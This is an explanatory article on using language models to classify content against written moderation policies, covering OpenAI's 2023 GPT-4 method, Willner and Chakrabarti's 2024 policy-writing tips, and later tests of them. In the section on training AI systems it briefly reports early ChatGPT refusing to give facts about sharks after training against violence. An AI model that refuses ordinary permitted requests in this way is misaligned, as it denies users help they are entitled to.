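# Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti on classifying content with written policies and language models, before Zentropi

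## Moderation before language models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 method of 2023

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images or messages an online platform allows, and acting on those decisions. A platform writes rules, called a content policy, and each item is then placed in one of the categories the policy defines, a task known as classification or labelling. Until about 2023, platforms relied on people to classify items one at a time and on programs that imitated those people's judgments. Large language models (LLMs) learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, so a platform could instead give a model the policy itself and ask it to apply the rules. Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had both spent years on these problems inside large companies, became advocates of that approach.

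Willner started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset their passwords, joined its first team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner* profile, he left in 2013, joined Airbnb in 2015 to build its community policy team, and moved to OpenAI in 2021, first as a consultant and then as its first head of trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse. Neowin dates his appointment as head to February 2022. He resigned in July 2023, citing the demands of the job and of young children. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* dates the announcement to Thursday 20 July, while Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) dates it to the Friday and adds that he would advise the company until the end of the year. Chakrabarti's background was in product. According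 to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Samidh Chakrabarti* profile, he worked at Google, ran civic integrity at Facebook from 2015 to 2021, covering elections and humanitarian crises, and was then chief product officer at Groq, which builds computing hardware for AI.

### People, and programs that copy them

In 2010 Willner and about a dozen colleagues at Facebook were deleting posts by hand, using a one-page checklist of forbidden material, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* He then began to draft rules that grew to hundreds of pages. Thousands of moderators, most of them employed by outside contractors, applied them. Platforms publish a summary of their policies, while the longer internal version spells out borderline cases so that thousands of people who have never met reach the same decision about the same photograph.

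Facebook and its competitors also built classifiers, programs that assign the labels automatically. Conventional classifiers learn from examples rather than from the policy itself. People label thousands of items, and the program is adjusted until its output matches theirs. In a Harvard talk in March 2024 (Iyer, *Transcript*, 2024), Willner called the result a "mathematical simulation" of what a moderator would have answered. These classifiers are fast and spare people from viewing the material, but they reproduce the inconsistency in the human labels, which Willner by then considered severe.

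The classifier also goes out of date when the policy changes. The platform has to retrain its moderators, wait while they label thousands or tens of thousands of items under the new rule, and then retrain the classifier. In the meantime, the classifier keeps enforcing the old policy.

OpenAI had built a classifier of this kind itself. In August 2022 it opened the Moderation endpoint, a free service that takes text from developers and returns scores for a set list of harms. OpenAI meant it for checking the output of its own models. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built it. The paper's taxonomy divides undesired content into sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Severe cases have their own labels, including S3 for sexual content involving minors, H2 for hateful content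 that threatens or calls for violence, and V2 for extremely graphic violence. Labels ending in zero cover acceptable material, such as sex education or hate speech quoted for commentary. The model predicts the five main categories plus S3, H2 and V2.

The model that produced those eight scores took a lot of work to train. One version of its training data combined about 90,000 public examples, 69,000 synthetic ones and 60,000 labelled items from OpenAI's own traffic. The team met regularly to review ambiguous cases, audited the annotators' labels category by category, and rewrote the instructions where annotators and auditors disagreed. Harmful items were rare, with self-harm appearing in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, so the team used earlier versions of the model to pick out likely or uncertain cases for people to label. About 40% of the items chosen this way fell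 into an undesired category, compared with 3.4% of items chosen at random.

Even so, the model learned accidental patterns in its training data. It could score the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful.

The paper also has evidence of how closely such a model is tied to its own categories. The team compared it with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On hateful content in OpenAI's own public test set, OpenAI's model scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On Jigsaw's "toxic" comments, a category that OpenAI's taxonomy lacks, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's model 0.93. A developer whose rules differed from OpenAI's could not adapt the endpoint by describing the difference; somebody would have had to collect and label new examples. The service still uses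 a fixed list of categories, which had grown to 13 in OpenAI's notes on its September 2024 model.

### The loop that OpenAI published

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could take the rules as text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) already described using it to find gaps in a taxonomy and to label training data. On 15 August OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) set out a procedure that any customer with access to the model could copy:

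1. Someone writes the policy. (VentureBeat noticed that OpenAI does not specify who, and presumed that people do it.)
2. Policy experts choose a small number of examples and label them according to the policy. These form the golden set.
3. GPT-4 receives the policy and the same examples, without the experts' answers, and assigns its own labels.
4. The experts look at the items on which they and GPT-4 differ, and ask the model for the reasoning behind its labels.
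5. Where the trouble lies in an ambiguous definition, they clarify the wording. Then they return to step 3, and repeat until the policy satisfies them.
6. Optionally, engineers use GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller model, that is, to train an existing model further on this one task, so that it can handle large volumes.

OpenAI illustrated the loop with a disagreement about theft, which Search Engine Journal's *Can GPT-4 Reduce The Human Cost Of Content Moderation?* recounts. The policy covered illicit behaviour and had a category, K3, for promoting non-violent harm. The expert labelled an item K3, but GPT-4 found no violation. When the expert asked why, GPT-4's answer showed that it had not counted property theft as a non-violent harm under K3. The remedy was to state in the policy that property theft is a non-violent harm, after which GPT-4 could label the item again under the clearer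 rule.

In steps 3 to 5, the experts edit a document, and the same model applies the new wording the next time it receives the document. Search Engine Journal describes this exchange as further training of the AI, but the method is new because these steps involve no training. With a conventional classifier, people would have had to respond to the same discovery about theft by relabeling the affected examples and training the program again.

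The procedure has a weakness that OpenAI does not discuss. If experts revise a policy until GPT-4 agrees with them on a small set of examples, agreement on that set will tend to rise even if the policy works no better on new items. The usual safeguard is a second labelled set that nobody consults while editing, and OpenAI's account does not include one. A vague rule is also not the only possible cause of disagreement. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, or the expert may have made a mistake, and rewriting the policy in those cases could do harm.

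Step 6 is a partial return to the older method. The small model learns from labels, and the platform must retrain it when the policy changes, but GPT-4 produces the new labels instead of people. OpenAI presented the step as a way to cope with scale. The cost of running a very large model on every post later led Willner and Chakrabarti to build a small one of their own.

OpenAI's main claim was that its method would shorten the cycle of revising a policy from months to hours. Lilian Weng, its head of safety systems, repeated the figure to Semafor and added that the method needs no large group of human moderators. The post contains no timed comparison, but it is easy to believe that the method is faster, since rerunning a model on a small golden set takes far less time than retraining a workforce. OpenAI also promised more consistent labels, arguing that people interpret rules differently and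 absorb changes at different speeds. It promised to reduce moderators' exposure to disturbing material as well. VentureBeat pointed out that workers in Kenya had labelled graphic text for OpenAI through a contractor, for less than two dollars an hour according to *Time* magazine, and that some reported lasting trauma.

OpenAI contrasted its method with Constitutional AI, which its competitor Anthropic had introduced in 2022. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and compares outputs using a short list of general principles, and those judgments are used to train a model's behaviour. OpenAI objected that this relies mainly on the model's "own internalized judgment" of what is safe, whereas a platform needs its own rules that it can change quickly. The contrast is partly fair, because a dating app and a news site may need opposite decisions about the same photograph, and general principles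 don't provide for that difference. But Constitutional AI was a way to train a chatbot, not to sort a platform's posts, and it also starts from written text, so the two methods differ mainly in their purpose and in how detailed their rules are. In the same post, OpenAI borrowed from Constitutional AI by proposing to use high-level descriptions of harm to find risks that no existing policy covered.

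Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone wrote the post. The acknowledgements list Willner and four others, including Todor Markov, a lead author of the 2022 paper, which Weng had also worked on. Chakrabarti is not named in the post. Willner had left his executive role almost four weeks before publication and was by then an adviser. He contributed to the loop, though how is unclear from the acknowledgements. The loop is therefore OpenAI's published method, and it would be wrong to credit it to Willner and Chakrabarti as a pair.

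### The comparison with human moderators

The post's only quantitative evidence is a bar chart comparing GPT-4 with two groups of human moderators. According to the caption, which McKay reproduces in *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation*, GPT-4's labelling is similar in quality to that of lightly trained moderators (Pool B), and experienced, well-trained moderators (Pool A) outperform both. Just Security lists sexual content involving minors, threatening hate, self-harm and graphic violence among the categories. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* adds that the well-trained moderators did better in every category, often by a small margin. These accounts give the ranking but not the scores. Semafor and VentureBeat both overstated the result by reporting that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators, when OpenAI had described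 the quality of their labelling only as "similar".

Those four categories correspond closely to S3, H2, SH and V2 in the 2022 taxonomy. If OpenAI used the same definitions, the chart measured how well GPT-4 applies categories that the company had been refining for at least a year. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether the model can learn an unfamiliar platform's policy in an afternoon, as OpenAI promises in the post.

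OpenAI's text does not give the number of items behind its bar chart, the wording of the policies that GPT-4 received, or the kinds of error it made. The kinds of error matter most to anyone thinking of using the method. A moderation system can miss violations or flag innocent posts, and where violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. At the rate that Markov and colleagues found for hateful threats, 0.017%, a million prompts would contain about 170 of them. A classifier that caught every one but wrongly flagged 1% of the other prompts would produce some 10,000 false alarms, or nearly 60 for each real threat. A platform cannot tell whether it would face that problem from a ranking of the model against two pools of moderators.

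### The first trial, and the reaction

Willner later said in the Harvard talk that trying GPT-4 on moderation was among the first things his team did when the model became available inside OpenAI, in "August of a couple of years ago". That is apparently August 2022, seven months before the public release, which fits Weng's statement to Semafor in August 2023 that the ability had emerged in GPT-4 roughly a year earlier. Willner said in Iyer that within a week or two, he and a couple of engineers had the model reading a policy document and matching his decisions more than 90% of the time.

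This is a recollection, and Willner did not say how many items he tested, which categories they covered, or what proportion violated the policy. The figure is hard to interpret without that proportion, because if nine items in ten were harmless, a program that labelled everything harmless would agree with him 90% of the time. Markov and colleagues had run into this problem when they audited their annotators. They deliberately drew more of the suspect items into each audit and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations that are caught. Willner may well have used a balanced set too, but this isn't clear from the talk. His figure also measures agreement with only one person. That is a sensible target for someone who wants a machine to apply a policy as its expert would, but it doesn't show whether a second expert would have agreed with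 him.

There is little record of his views at the time. He and Markov appeared in 2023 on a podcast, Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, while he was still head of trust and safety. The published notes list the moderation of ChatGPT, the testing of GPT-4 by people trying to make it misbehave, and the trade-offs of the job, but don't mention classification from a written policy. In August he was more specific, telling the newsletter *Platformer* that GPT-4 was probably not more accurate than he was, but was "competitive for at least some categories" with the median working moderator. He added that people were still learning how to use it. The bar chart shows a similar result for GPT-4's accuracy.

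*Platformer* also spoke to Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose students had tested GPT-4 that spring against their own models and Perspective. He said GPT-4 often performed best after a little work on the instructions, although it tended to return paragraphs when the students wanted a number.

Both sets of remarks reached a wider audience through Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation*, which was much more sceptical. It first questioned whether GPT-4 gives the same answer twice. Language models choose words by probability, so identical inputs can produce different outputs, which is awkward in moderation, where users complain most about unequal treatment. OpenAI had claimed consistency as a benefit but reported no test of the model labelling the same items repeatedly. Such a test would be easy to run and could answer the objection.

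Techdirt's second worry, about people who act in bad faith, is more serious. Experienced abusers disguise their posts as legitimate and then protest when a moderator removes them. Recognizing this takes suspicion and often knowledge of the account's history, and a model gets neither from a policy and a single post. A platform could supply the history, but OpenAI's loop doesn't provide for this.

The third objection was that nobody can know whether GPT-4's explanation of a label is the true one. This matters less inside the loop, where an explanation is only a hint about which sentence to rewrite, and the experts test the hint by running the item again. An explanation sent to a user whose post was removed has to meet a higher standard. Techdirt had this case in mind because the European Union's Digital Services Act was about to require platforms to give reasons for most such decisions.

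OpenAI had already warned in its post that training may have introduced biases into the model's judgments. It said that people should monitor and validate the results, and it reserved complex edge cases for human experts. In their podcast notes, published by Stanford Law School, Stamos and the legal scholar Evelyn Douek described the method as an experimental way to update policies and then help human experts enforce them. They added that readers had to go to the post itself to see this.

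## The January 2024 guide to writing policies for language models

By January 2024 Willner and Chakrabarti were working together at Stanford University as non-resident fellows in the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies, part of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. In the Harvard talk that Iyer published, Willner said they had ended up in the same fellowship "sort of coincidentally, having very similar thoughts". Willner still advised OpenAI and reportedly did contract work for the company. This was a possible conflict of interest when he recommended models like GPT-4 for a new use, although he and Chakrabarti were frank about the models' faults.

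Willner and Chakrabarti set out their advice in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, an essay that the online magazine Tech Policy Press published on 29 January 2024. Their main claim is that an LLM can do the central work of moderation directly, by sorting content according to rules that people have written and can read. They called this the greatest change to moderation in at least a decade. In the simplest version, the prompt (the text a model receives as input) consists of the whole policy document and the item to classify.

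OpenAI's 2023 post was mostly about revising a policy against a golden set. The essay is about how to write the policy to begin with, because Willner and Chakrabarti had found the method "quite brittle". Models lacked an intuitive understanding of human norms and tended to "lose the plot" when the instructions were long. A policy that works for human moderators may therefore fail with a model, and there were few established practices for writing one that a model could follow.

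### The six tips

The advice is for people using off-the-shelf models, meaning general-purpose LLMs without further training for the task. Tips 1 to 3 cover the document's layout and order, and tips 4 to 6 cover its definitions.

1. Write in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, bold type and lists with ordinary characters such as # and *. Markdown is common on the web and so in the text from which models learn, and it seemed to help models relate one section to another. Willner and Chakrabarti recommend bold type for a key term where the policy defines it and at every later use.
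2. Order the categories like a series of sieves. A model tends to put an item in the first category that fits, so the item never reaches the later ones. The most common categories should come first, which often means describing permitted content before forbidden content. A category that the platform cannot afford to miss should also move up. If one category lies inside another, the narrower one goes first: child sexual abuse material before sexual content in general.
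3. Tell the model to reason step by step, and explain how each new section relates to the ones before it. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.
4. Define important terms once, then use them to build more complex definitions. When a hate-speech policy did not list the groups it protected, models would overlook some, such as those defined by gender, or extend protection to others, such as hobbyists.
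5. Make the categories granular, with separate ones for hate speech, threats, harassment and slurs, say, in place of a single "Prohibited Speech". When a model misapplies a broad category, it is hard to find out which part of the definition confused it. Broad labels are also of little use to a platform that needs fine distinctions.
6. For each category, list similar content that does not belong, and then the content that does. Exclusions come first because most items will not belong to any given category. The two lists together show the model where the boundary runs.

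The advice on order can give conflicting results. Planning a hate crime, for example, is rare but important, so frequency would put it near the end of a policy and importance would put it near the beginning. Willner and Chakrabarti write that a higher position will "bias the model" towards a category, which should catch more real cases but also produce more false alarms. They do not discuss how to balance the two.

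The tips could also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Definitions, extra categories and paired lists all make a policy longer, and models had trouble following long instructions. The essay gives no length at which the added detail starts to do harm.

### The hate-speech policy, applied

Willner and Chakrabarti illustrate the tips with parts of a hate-speech policy. It names twelve protected characteristics, including nationality, religion and disability, and defines a protected class as a group of people who share one. It also lists characteristics that it does not protect, such as profession, hobby and political party. The policy has four categories:

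- HS0, non-hateful text, has no mention of a protected class or characteristic, or only neutral and positive mentions.
- HS1, hate crime text, plans or organises illegal acts against a protected class or one of its members.
- HS2, dehumanizing hate text, wishes harm on such people, celebrates it, or implies that they are less than fully human.
- HS3, contextualized hate text, includes hateful language within a passage that explains or recounts something and is not hateful as a whole.

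The model first checks whether the text fits HS0, and stops if it does. Otherwise it chooses the most severe category that applies, from HS1 (most severe) to HS3 (least severe).

"Accountants ruin every party" is HS0. It is unkind, but it targets people only by profession, which is not a protected characteristic. A proposal to slash accountants' tyres would also be HS0, since the policy explicitly excludes property damage against unprotected groups from HS1. A platform would need a separate policy on threats to catch it. Both results are intended, and the definitions matter because a model relying on its own idea of hatefulness might well flag both.

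"Let's keep the Belgians off our quiz team" is harder to classify. The general definition of HS1 requires an illegal activity, and choosing a quiz team among friends is hardly illegal. But the list of inclusions covers planning the "exclusion" of a protected class, without repeating that condition. A model that followed the list would give this sentence the most severe label in the policy, which also covers plans for genocide.

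The sentence "My grandfather's landlord used to call Belgians animals, and he never forgot it" is presumably meant for HS3, since the writer is recounting an insult. But the insult itself meets the test for HS2, and the model has to choose the most severe category that applies. The result depends on whether the model treats reporting an insult as making it. The advice about sieves suggests a fix, which is to put HS3 before HS2 and tell the model to stop if the text fits HS3.

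"Belgians are terrible cooks" seems to fit none of the four categories. It mentions a nationality negatively, so it isn't HS0. It plans nothing, wishes no harm and does not dehumanize anyone, which rules out HS1 and HS2, and there is no surrounding account to make it HS3. The model will still produce a label, but the policy gives no basis for choosing one. A platform could reasonably allow or forbid such remarks, but nobody has made that decision here, and a reader of the four definitions could easily miss the omission.

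Two of the most experienced people in the field wrote and published this text, but it has smaller slips as well. The list of what HS1 "includes" ends with an exclusion (planning the genocide of an unprotected group is *not* HS1), which belongs in the list above. The definition of HS2 uses the term "protected category group", which the policy never defines, although it does define "protected class". Age appears among neither the protected nor the unprotected characteristics. These are extracts chosen to illustrate tips, and only HS1 comes with its full lists, so a complete version may have been tidier.

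Willner and Chakrabarti concede much of this. They say policies written their way can feel "quite onerous to write and maintain" and can be so repetitive that people struggle to read them. They also concede that general models were too slow and expensive for most live moderation, and predict specialised ones. Readability matters because people have to find the mistakes in a policy. Running labelled examples through the policy, as in OpenAI's loop, would help people find some of them. An expert who tried to label the remark about Belgian cooking would notice the missing category at once. But the test could miss the misplaced exclusion, because a model might give the right answer despite it.

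### Later tests of the advice

The essay contains no test data. Willner and Chakrabarti write that they drew on "direct experimentation" and on their time at OpenAI and Facebook, but they do not report how many items they classified or how much accuracy changed when they followed a tip. Their claims that Markdown and exclusions help are practitioners' observations. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on the small model that the pair went on to build, cites the essay for the statement that off-the-shelf LLMs are cumbersome to use in moderation.

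Researchers at Spotify ran the most direct test a year later. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) used 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists and that moderators at a large music platform had labelled. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, the same policy in several wordings and compared its labels with the moderators'. They reported results for six labels, including hate, self-harm and "not violating", and averaged five runs for each wording.

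The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, which supports the advice to give a policy a visible structure. The researchers also compared plain text with XML, YAML and JSON, three formats that programmers use for structured data, and found that the choice affected accuracy. They did not include Markdown in that comparison, so the results do not show that it is the best way to structure a policy.

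The results help to resolve the essay's tension over policy length. A verbose version of the policy, which described the same rules more elaborately, did worst. When the researchers instead added new facts and examples in stages, average accuracy rose, although the effect varied between categories. So detail seems to help when it gives the model new information, but padding seems to hurt. Each of the eight items in the HS1 lists opens with the same phrase and closes by stating the verdict twice, so a shorter version might have worked better.

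Palla and colleagues also found that two versions of a policy can have almost the same overall score but label some requests differently, a problem the essay does not prepare its readers for. A version with altered punctuation scored 0.7890 and a more concise version 0.7897, yet they disagreed on some requests. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A platform that tidied its policy's punctuation and checked only the overall score would conclude that nothing had changed, while some users would find that a post allowed last week was now forbidden under the same rule. Palla and colleagues recommend testing a policy in several plausible formats and recording every edit with the reason for it.

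Students at Stanford ran into similar problems in 2024, when a course on trust and safety had them build moderation bots for the chat service Discord. Sixteen of the 161 students later described the work in interviews. They found the models sensitive to small changes in wording, and a prompt that suited one model could fail with another. Longer prompts often improved detection of a particular harm but worsened the model's reasoning. One student thought a policy had to specify everything or nothing, because a model given an example of bullying might enforce the rule only against the kinds listed, which is a risk with lists of inclusions. A group working on "pig-butchering" scams, in which the scammer befriends the victim before asking for money, told its model that appeals to kindness were a warning sign, and the model began to flag innocent chats.

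Many student groups did well with step-by-step instructions. One group asked its model first whether a statement was false, and only then whether it could cause harm. This evidence is weak because the students volunteered for the interviews, had only a few weeks to build their bots, and often tested them on data with an unrealistically high share of harmful posts. But it is consistent with a more careful experiment on the problem that separates HS2 from HS3.

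Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that a group is born greedy uses the slur, while someone who writes that the charge of greed comes from medieval stereotypes mentions it to reject it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could tell the difference. They paired hateful statements and misinformation with counterspeech, meaning replies that argued against them. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether a text used or mentioned such language, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

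A moderation system would normally check instead whether the text is hate speech. On that task, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.89% of the counterspeech, plus or minus about five points. The researchers then changed the prompt to explain the distinction between hate speech and counterspeech, give examples of both and tell the model to think step by step. False alarms fell to 1.55%, while the share of real hate speech that the model caught slipped from 80% to just under 78%. Explaining the distinction alone reduced false alarms to 5.41%, and giving examples alone reduced them to 5.02%. The researchers didn't test step-by-step reasoning alone, so its contribution is uncertain, but the combination clearly worked better than either of the other two changes alone.

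This is good evidence for two of the tips, on step-by-step reasoning and on defining what a category leaves out. With the basic prompts, the model could answer only with a single letter, but with the step-by-step version it wrote out its reasoning first. A platform that copies the essay's instruction to think step by step, but accepts only a label in reply, may not get the same benefit from a model that does no reasoning of its own beforehand. Careful definitions also don't guarantee equal treatment of different groups. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 12% of the counterspeech defending Jewish people and about 1% of the counterspeech defending women.

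GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and newer ones may be less fragile, but models still confused use and mention in autumn 2025. Kristina Gligorić told a Stanford conference that models, including the latest commercial ones, typically failed to tell counterspeech from the speech it opposed in at least 15–20% of cases, according to Bernard's *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025). She said step-by-step prompting reduced the errors substantially. Her range is close to GPT-4's error rate when her team asked it directly to distinguish use from mention. GPT-4 erred less than half as often when judging whether counterspeech should be removed, so the range may overstate how often a platform would remove it by mistake.

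General models also still differ in how closely they follow a given policy. Zentropi, the company that Willner and Chakrabarti later founded, scores models on steerability, meaning how well their labels follow changes in the policy text. In Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), GPT-5.4 scores 0.777 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.516. Zentropi sells a competing model, so its ranking calls for some caution, but a gap this large suggests that a policy tuned for one model still needs testing on another.

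The advice about sieves has the least evidence. Neither Palla and colleagues nor Gligorić and colleagues varied the order of categories. Earlier work that Palla's team cites found that models did worse when relevant information moved to a different place in a long prompt. Order therefore plausibly matters, but this doesn't show that common categories should come first. A platform could test this by shuffling the categories and reclassifying the same items.

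### The phrase "policy as prompt", and a tool for rewriting policies

Willner and Chakrabarti described the method in January 2024 without calling it "policy as prompt". The closest wording from that period is in Iyer's summary of Willner's March talk, which mentions including the policy document "as a prompt for each decision". Palla and colleagues introduced "policy-as-prompt" in February 2025 as their own term for the approach, and it is still in use.

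Palla and colleagues also worry more broadly that experts who write for a model will come to prefer rules that the model handles well, even where those rules serve the platform's users badly. Nuanced judgments would turn into simple yes-or-no tests, and different communities would end up with much the same policy. The essay is open to this objection, since all six of its tips involve adapting the writing to the model. But large platforms had long favoured simple tests, because thousands of contractors had to apply their rules in the same way. The strength of the objection depends on whether a model can handle more nuance than a contractor under time pressure, which the tests of wording and format do not address.

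*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) goes further, arguing that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and so needs deliberation and appeals as well as a prompt. The 2024 guide does not deny this, since it covers only how to sort content into categories. The criticism applies to a platform that treats sorting as all of moderation.

Willner still considered the rules difficult to write after the early models. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026), he wrote that the hardest part of a moderation system had always been turning a person's judgment about what crosses a line into something a machine can apply consistently, not the system's scale.

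The Content Policy Compiler, which appeared in February 2024, was an early attempt to automate some of that work. It rewrote a content policy into a form better suited to an LLM, much as a programming compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a computer can run. This would address the complaint that policies written for models are tiresome for people, because staff could maintain a readable version and leave the headings, bold type and repeated definitions to the tool. They would still have to check its output against labelled examples, since even a rewording that keeps the meaning can change individual decisions. Someone would also still have to decide whether to allow the remark about Belgian cooking, because the hate-speech policy had no category for it and a faithful translation would not add one.

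## Willner's 2024 case for machine classification, and the objections to it

In their January essay, Willner and Chakrabarti advised platforms on how to write policies for a language model. Willner explained why platforms should use one in *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024), a lunchtime talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on 20 March. Questions took up about as much time as his argument. He described himself as a practitioner rather than an academic, and he drew his evidence mostly from memory.

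### The argument

Willner began with the usual explanations for bad moderation: platforms don't care, won't spend the money, or have bad values. He compared the debate to the problem of evil in theology, which asks how a good and all-powerful God could allow suffering. Critics of Facebook tend to doubt that Mark Zuckerberg is good, whereas Willner doubted that he was all-powerful. "We're bad at content moderation because we're bad at content moderation," he said, in the transcript that Iyer published. His case can be set out in steps:

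1. Moderation fails mainly because platforms are poor at classification, not because they hold the wrong values.
2. People are poor at classifying content on this scale, partly for reasons that better pay and training would not remove.
3. Conventional classifiers copy people's labels, so they inherit people's faults.
4. An LLM can read the rules and apply them, so it does the task itself.
5. Used in this way, an LLM can do better than both people and conventional classifiers under real working conditions.
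6. Platforms should therefore move most front-line classification to LLMs, while people write the rules and oversee the results.

Willner's main example of the gap between values and classification was photographs of breastfeeding. He thought it fairly obvious that mothers should be able to post them on Facebook, but it was hard to get a whole moderation system to tell them apart from other nudity every time. Similarly, almost everyone would allow the Pulitzer-winning photograph of a girl after a napalm attack in Vietnam, but moderators can only exempt prizewinning photographs that they recognise. He thought people argued about values because everyone has some, much as the board of a nuclear plant might spend its meeting on the colour of the bicycle shed.

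He also had a moral reason for the conclusion, which was that moderation exposes people to disturbing material. He compared improving moderators' pay, breaks and counselling to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the job. Just Security found this argument somewhat appealing because platforms had failed to improve the work for 15 years, but pointed out that people also have to label disturbing material to make LLMs safe.

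The weakest inference is from step 4 to step 5, because a program can perform a task directly and still perform it badly. Willner supported step 5 with the internal GPT-4 trial, in which the model matched his own decisions more than 90% of the time, and with the observation that models don't get bored or forget the rules. He added that the largest models could take in hundreds of pages. But they may not follow everything they take in. He and Chakrabarti had warned in January that models lost track of long instructions, and a 2024 study cited in Huang's *Content moderation by LLM* (2025) found that accuracy fell when a model received several policies at once.

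### The evidence that people are bad at it

Willner said a policy writer can expect moderators to use a document of perhaps five or six pages. Facebook's full rules were far longer, so he presumably meant the rules on one subject. He said moderators read the rules once, use them a couple of times, form a rough impression and work from that until a manager corrects them. By the next day they can't say why they made a particular decision, because they have made a thousand others. Those who can find better work leave, and he put the average stay in Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams at about nine months.

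Willner described twelve full-time Facebook employees who had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects these reports in the United States. When Facebook asked them to separately sort material into items to report and items not to report, they agreed only about 40% of the time. Willner said agreement was worse on most other subjects.

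The 40% figure cannot be the average agreement between pairs of reviewers, because when twelve people choose between two answers, that average cannot fall below 45%, even if every item splits them six against six. It probably means that all twelve gave the same answer on 40% of the items, which would happen if each person independently gave the usual answer about 93% of the time. An error rate of about 7% is still worrying for material of this kind, but it doesn't show that people were less consistent than GPT-4. Twelve reviewers who each matched Willner 90% of the time, and erred independently, would all match him on only 28% of items.

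Real errors cluster on difficult items, so these calculations are only a guide. Willner also didn't say how Facebook chose the material. The story is good evidence that experienced people disagree about a subject where most outsiders would expect consensus, but poor evidence of how people compare with machines.

Willner also described Facebook's first attempt to outsource nudity moderation to India. The rules listed forbidden things and then banned anything else that was sexually explicit. Moderators began removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands. He took this to show that people lack a shared common sense, so a policy cannot rely on it.

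### The same problem in training AI systems

Willner argued briefly that AI developers face the same difficulty in alignment, the problem of making a model behave as they intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. In a variant, another AI system judges the answers. Both methods depend on sorting answers into good and bad, and mistakes in the sorting affect how the model behaves. Developers also use filters to check users' requests and the finished model's answers, which is ordinary content moderation.

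Willner gave the first public version of ChatGPT as an example of a model applying its training too broadly. OpenAI had trained it not to help with violence or describe it graphically, and it then refused to give facts about sharks.

This point also complicates his own case. A general-purpose LLM has usually been through such training before a platform gives it a policy, so it already reflects judgments about acceptable content. A model that had learned to treat sharks as violence might misapply a policy that plainly allowed wildlife facts. A classifier that copies human decisions and an LLM that applies written rules therefore differ in degree. An audience member asked whether models could be no better than the best human raters. Willner suspected that models would surpass people even at their best, and was certain that they would surpass people under actual working conditions, which he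 called a low target.

### What he expected to change

Willner was most confident about the change in how platforms write rules. He called existing policy work "basically astrology", because writers had to guess how moderators would react to their words and waited months to find out. With a model, they could test each edit immediately, as in OpenAI's loop. Bernard reports that Willner made the same point at a Stanford conference in September 2025, comparing the older practice to designing aircraft without a wind tunnel.

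He also expected platforms to store a reason for every decision, and to offer standards that varied by country or even by person. Volunteers on a site like Reddit could supervise a model instead of reading every post, which would let ordinary people run large communities in their spare time. A phone assistant might interrupt a scam call to someone's grandmother. Writers might discuss a post with a model in the text box before publishing it, an idea he admitted was possibly creepy. He said many of these ideas were probably bad, and claimed only that they were no longer impossible. Asked about timing, he said five years, mainly because he couldn't see further ahead than that.

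Willner predicted that if platforms became good at applying rules, people would fight more about what the rules should be, so better classification would make values matter more. This prediction is somewhat at odds with his opening. Several objections to his case are about who would then control the rules, and about the values already present in the model.

### Invented answers, bias and explanations

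Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating false things with confidence. When asked about this, Willner replied that the model receives the policy with every item, so it can work from that text instead of from memory. He said this helped a great deal but did not fully solve the problem, and that people made strange decisions too.

The reply works better for some rules than for others. A hate-speech policy can contain nearly everything a model needs to apply it, but to apply a rule against false claims about an election, the model must also know what happened in the election. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a human-rights report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), found models unreliable at detecting misinformation for similar reasons. A platform could supply the missing facts, and Willner suggested connecting models to databases, but someone would have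 to keep the databases accurate during a fast-moving event.

Willner accepted that models would treat some people unfairly. He preferred the models' biases to those of a workforce because they were "static engineering-shaped problems". Moderators turn over every nine months, so a platform is always dealing with new biases. But it can test a single model repeatedly, find a pattern of bias and try to correct it.

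This argument is reasonable, but the bias stays fixed only if the model does. *Watch Your Language* (2023) reports that LLMs' performance in applying community rules shifted as the models changed, for reasons the researchers could not identify. A platform that rents a model may have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates it.

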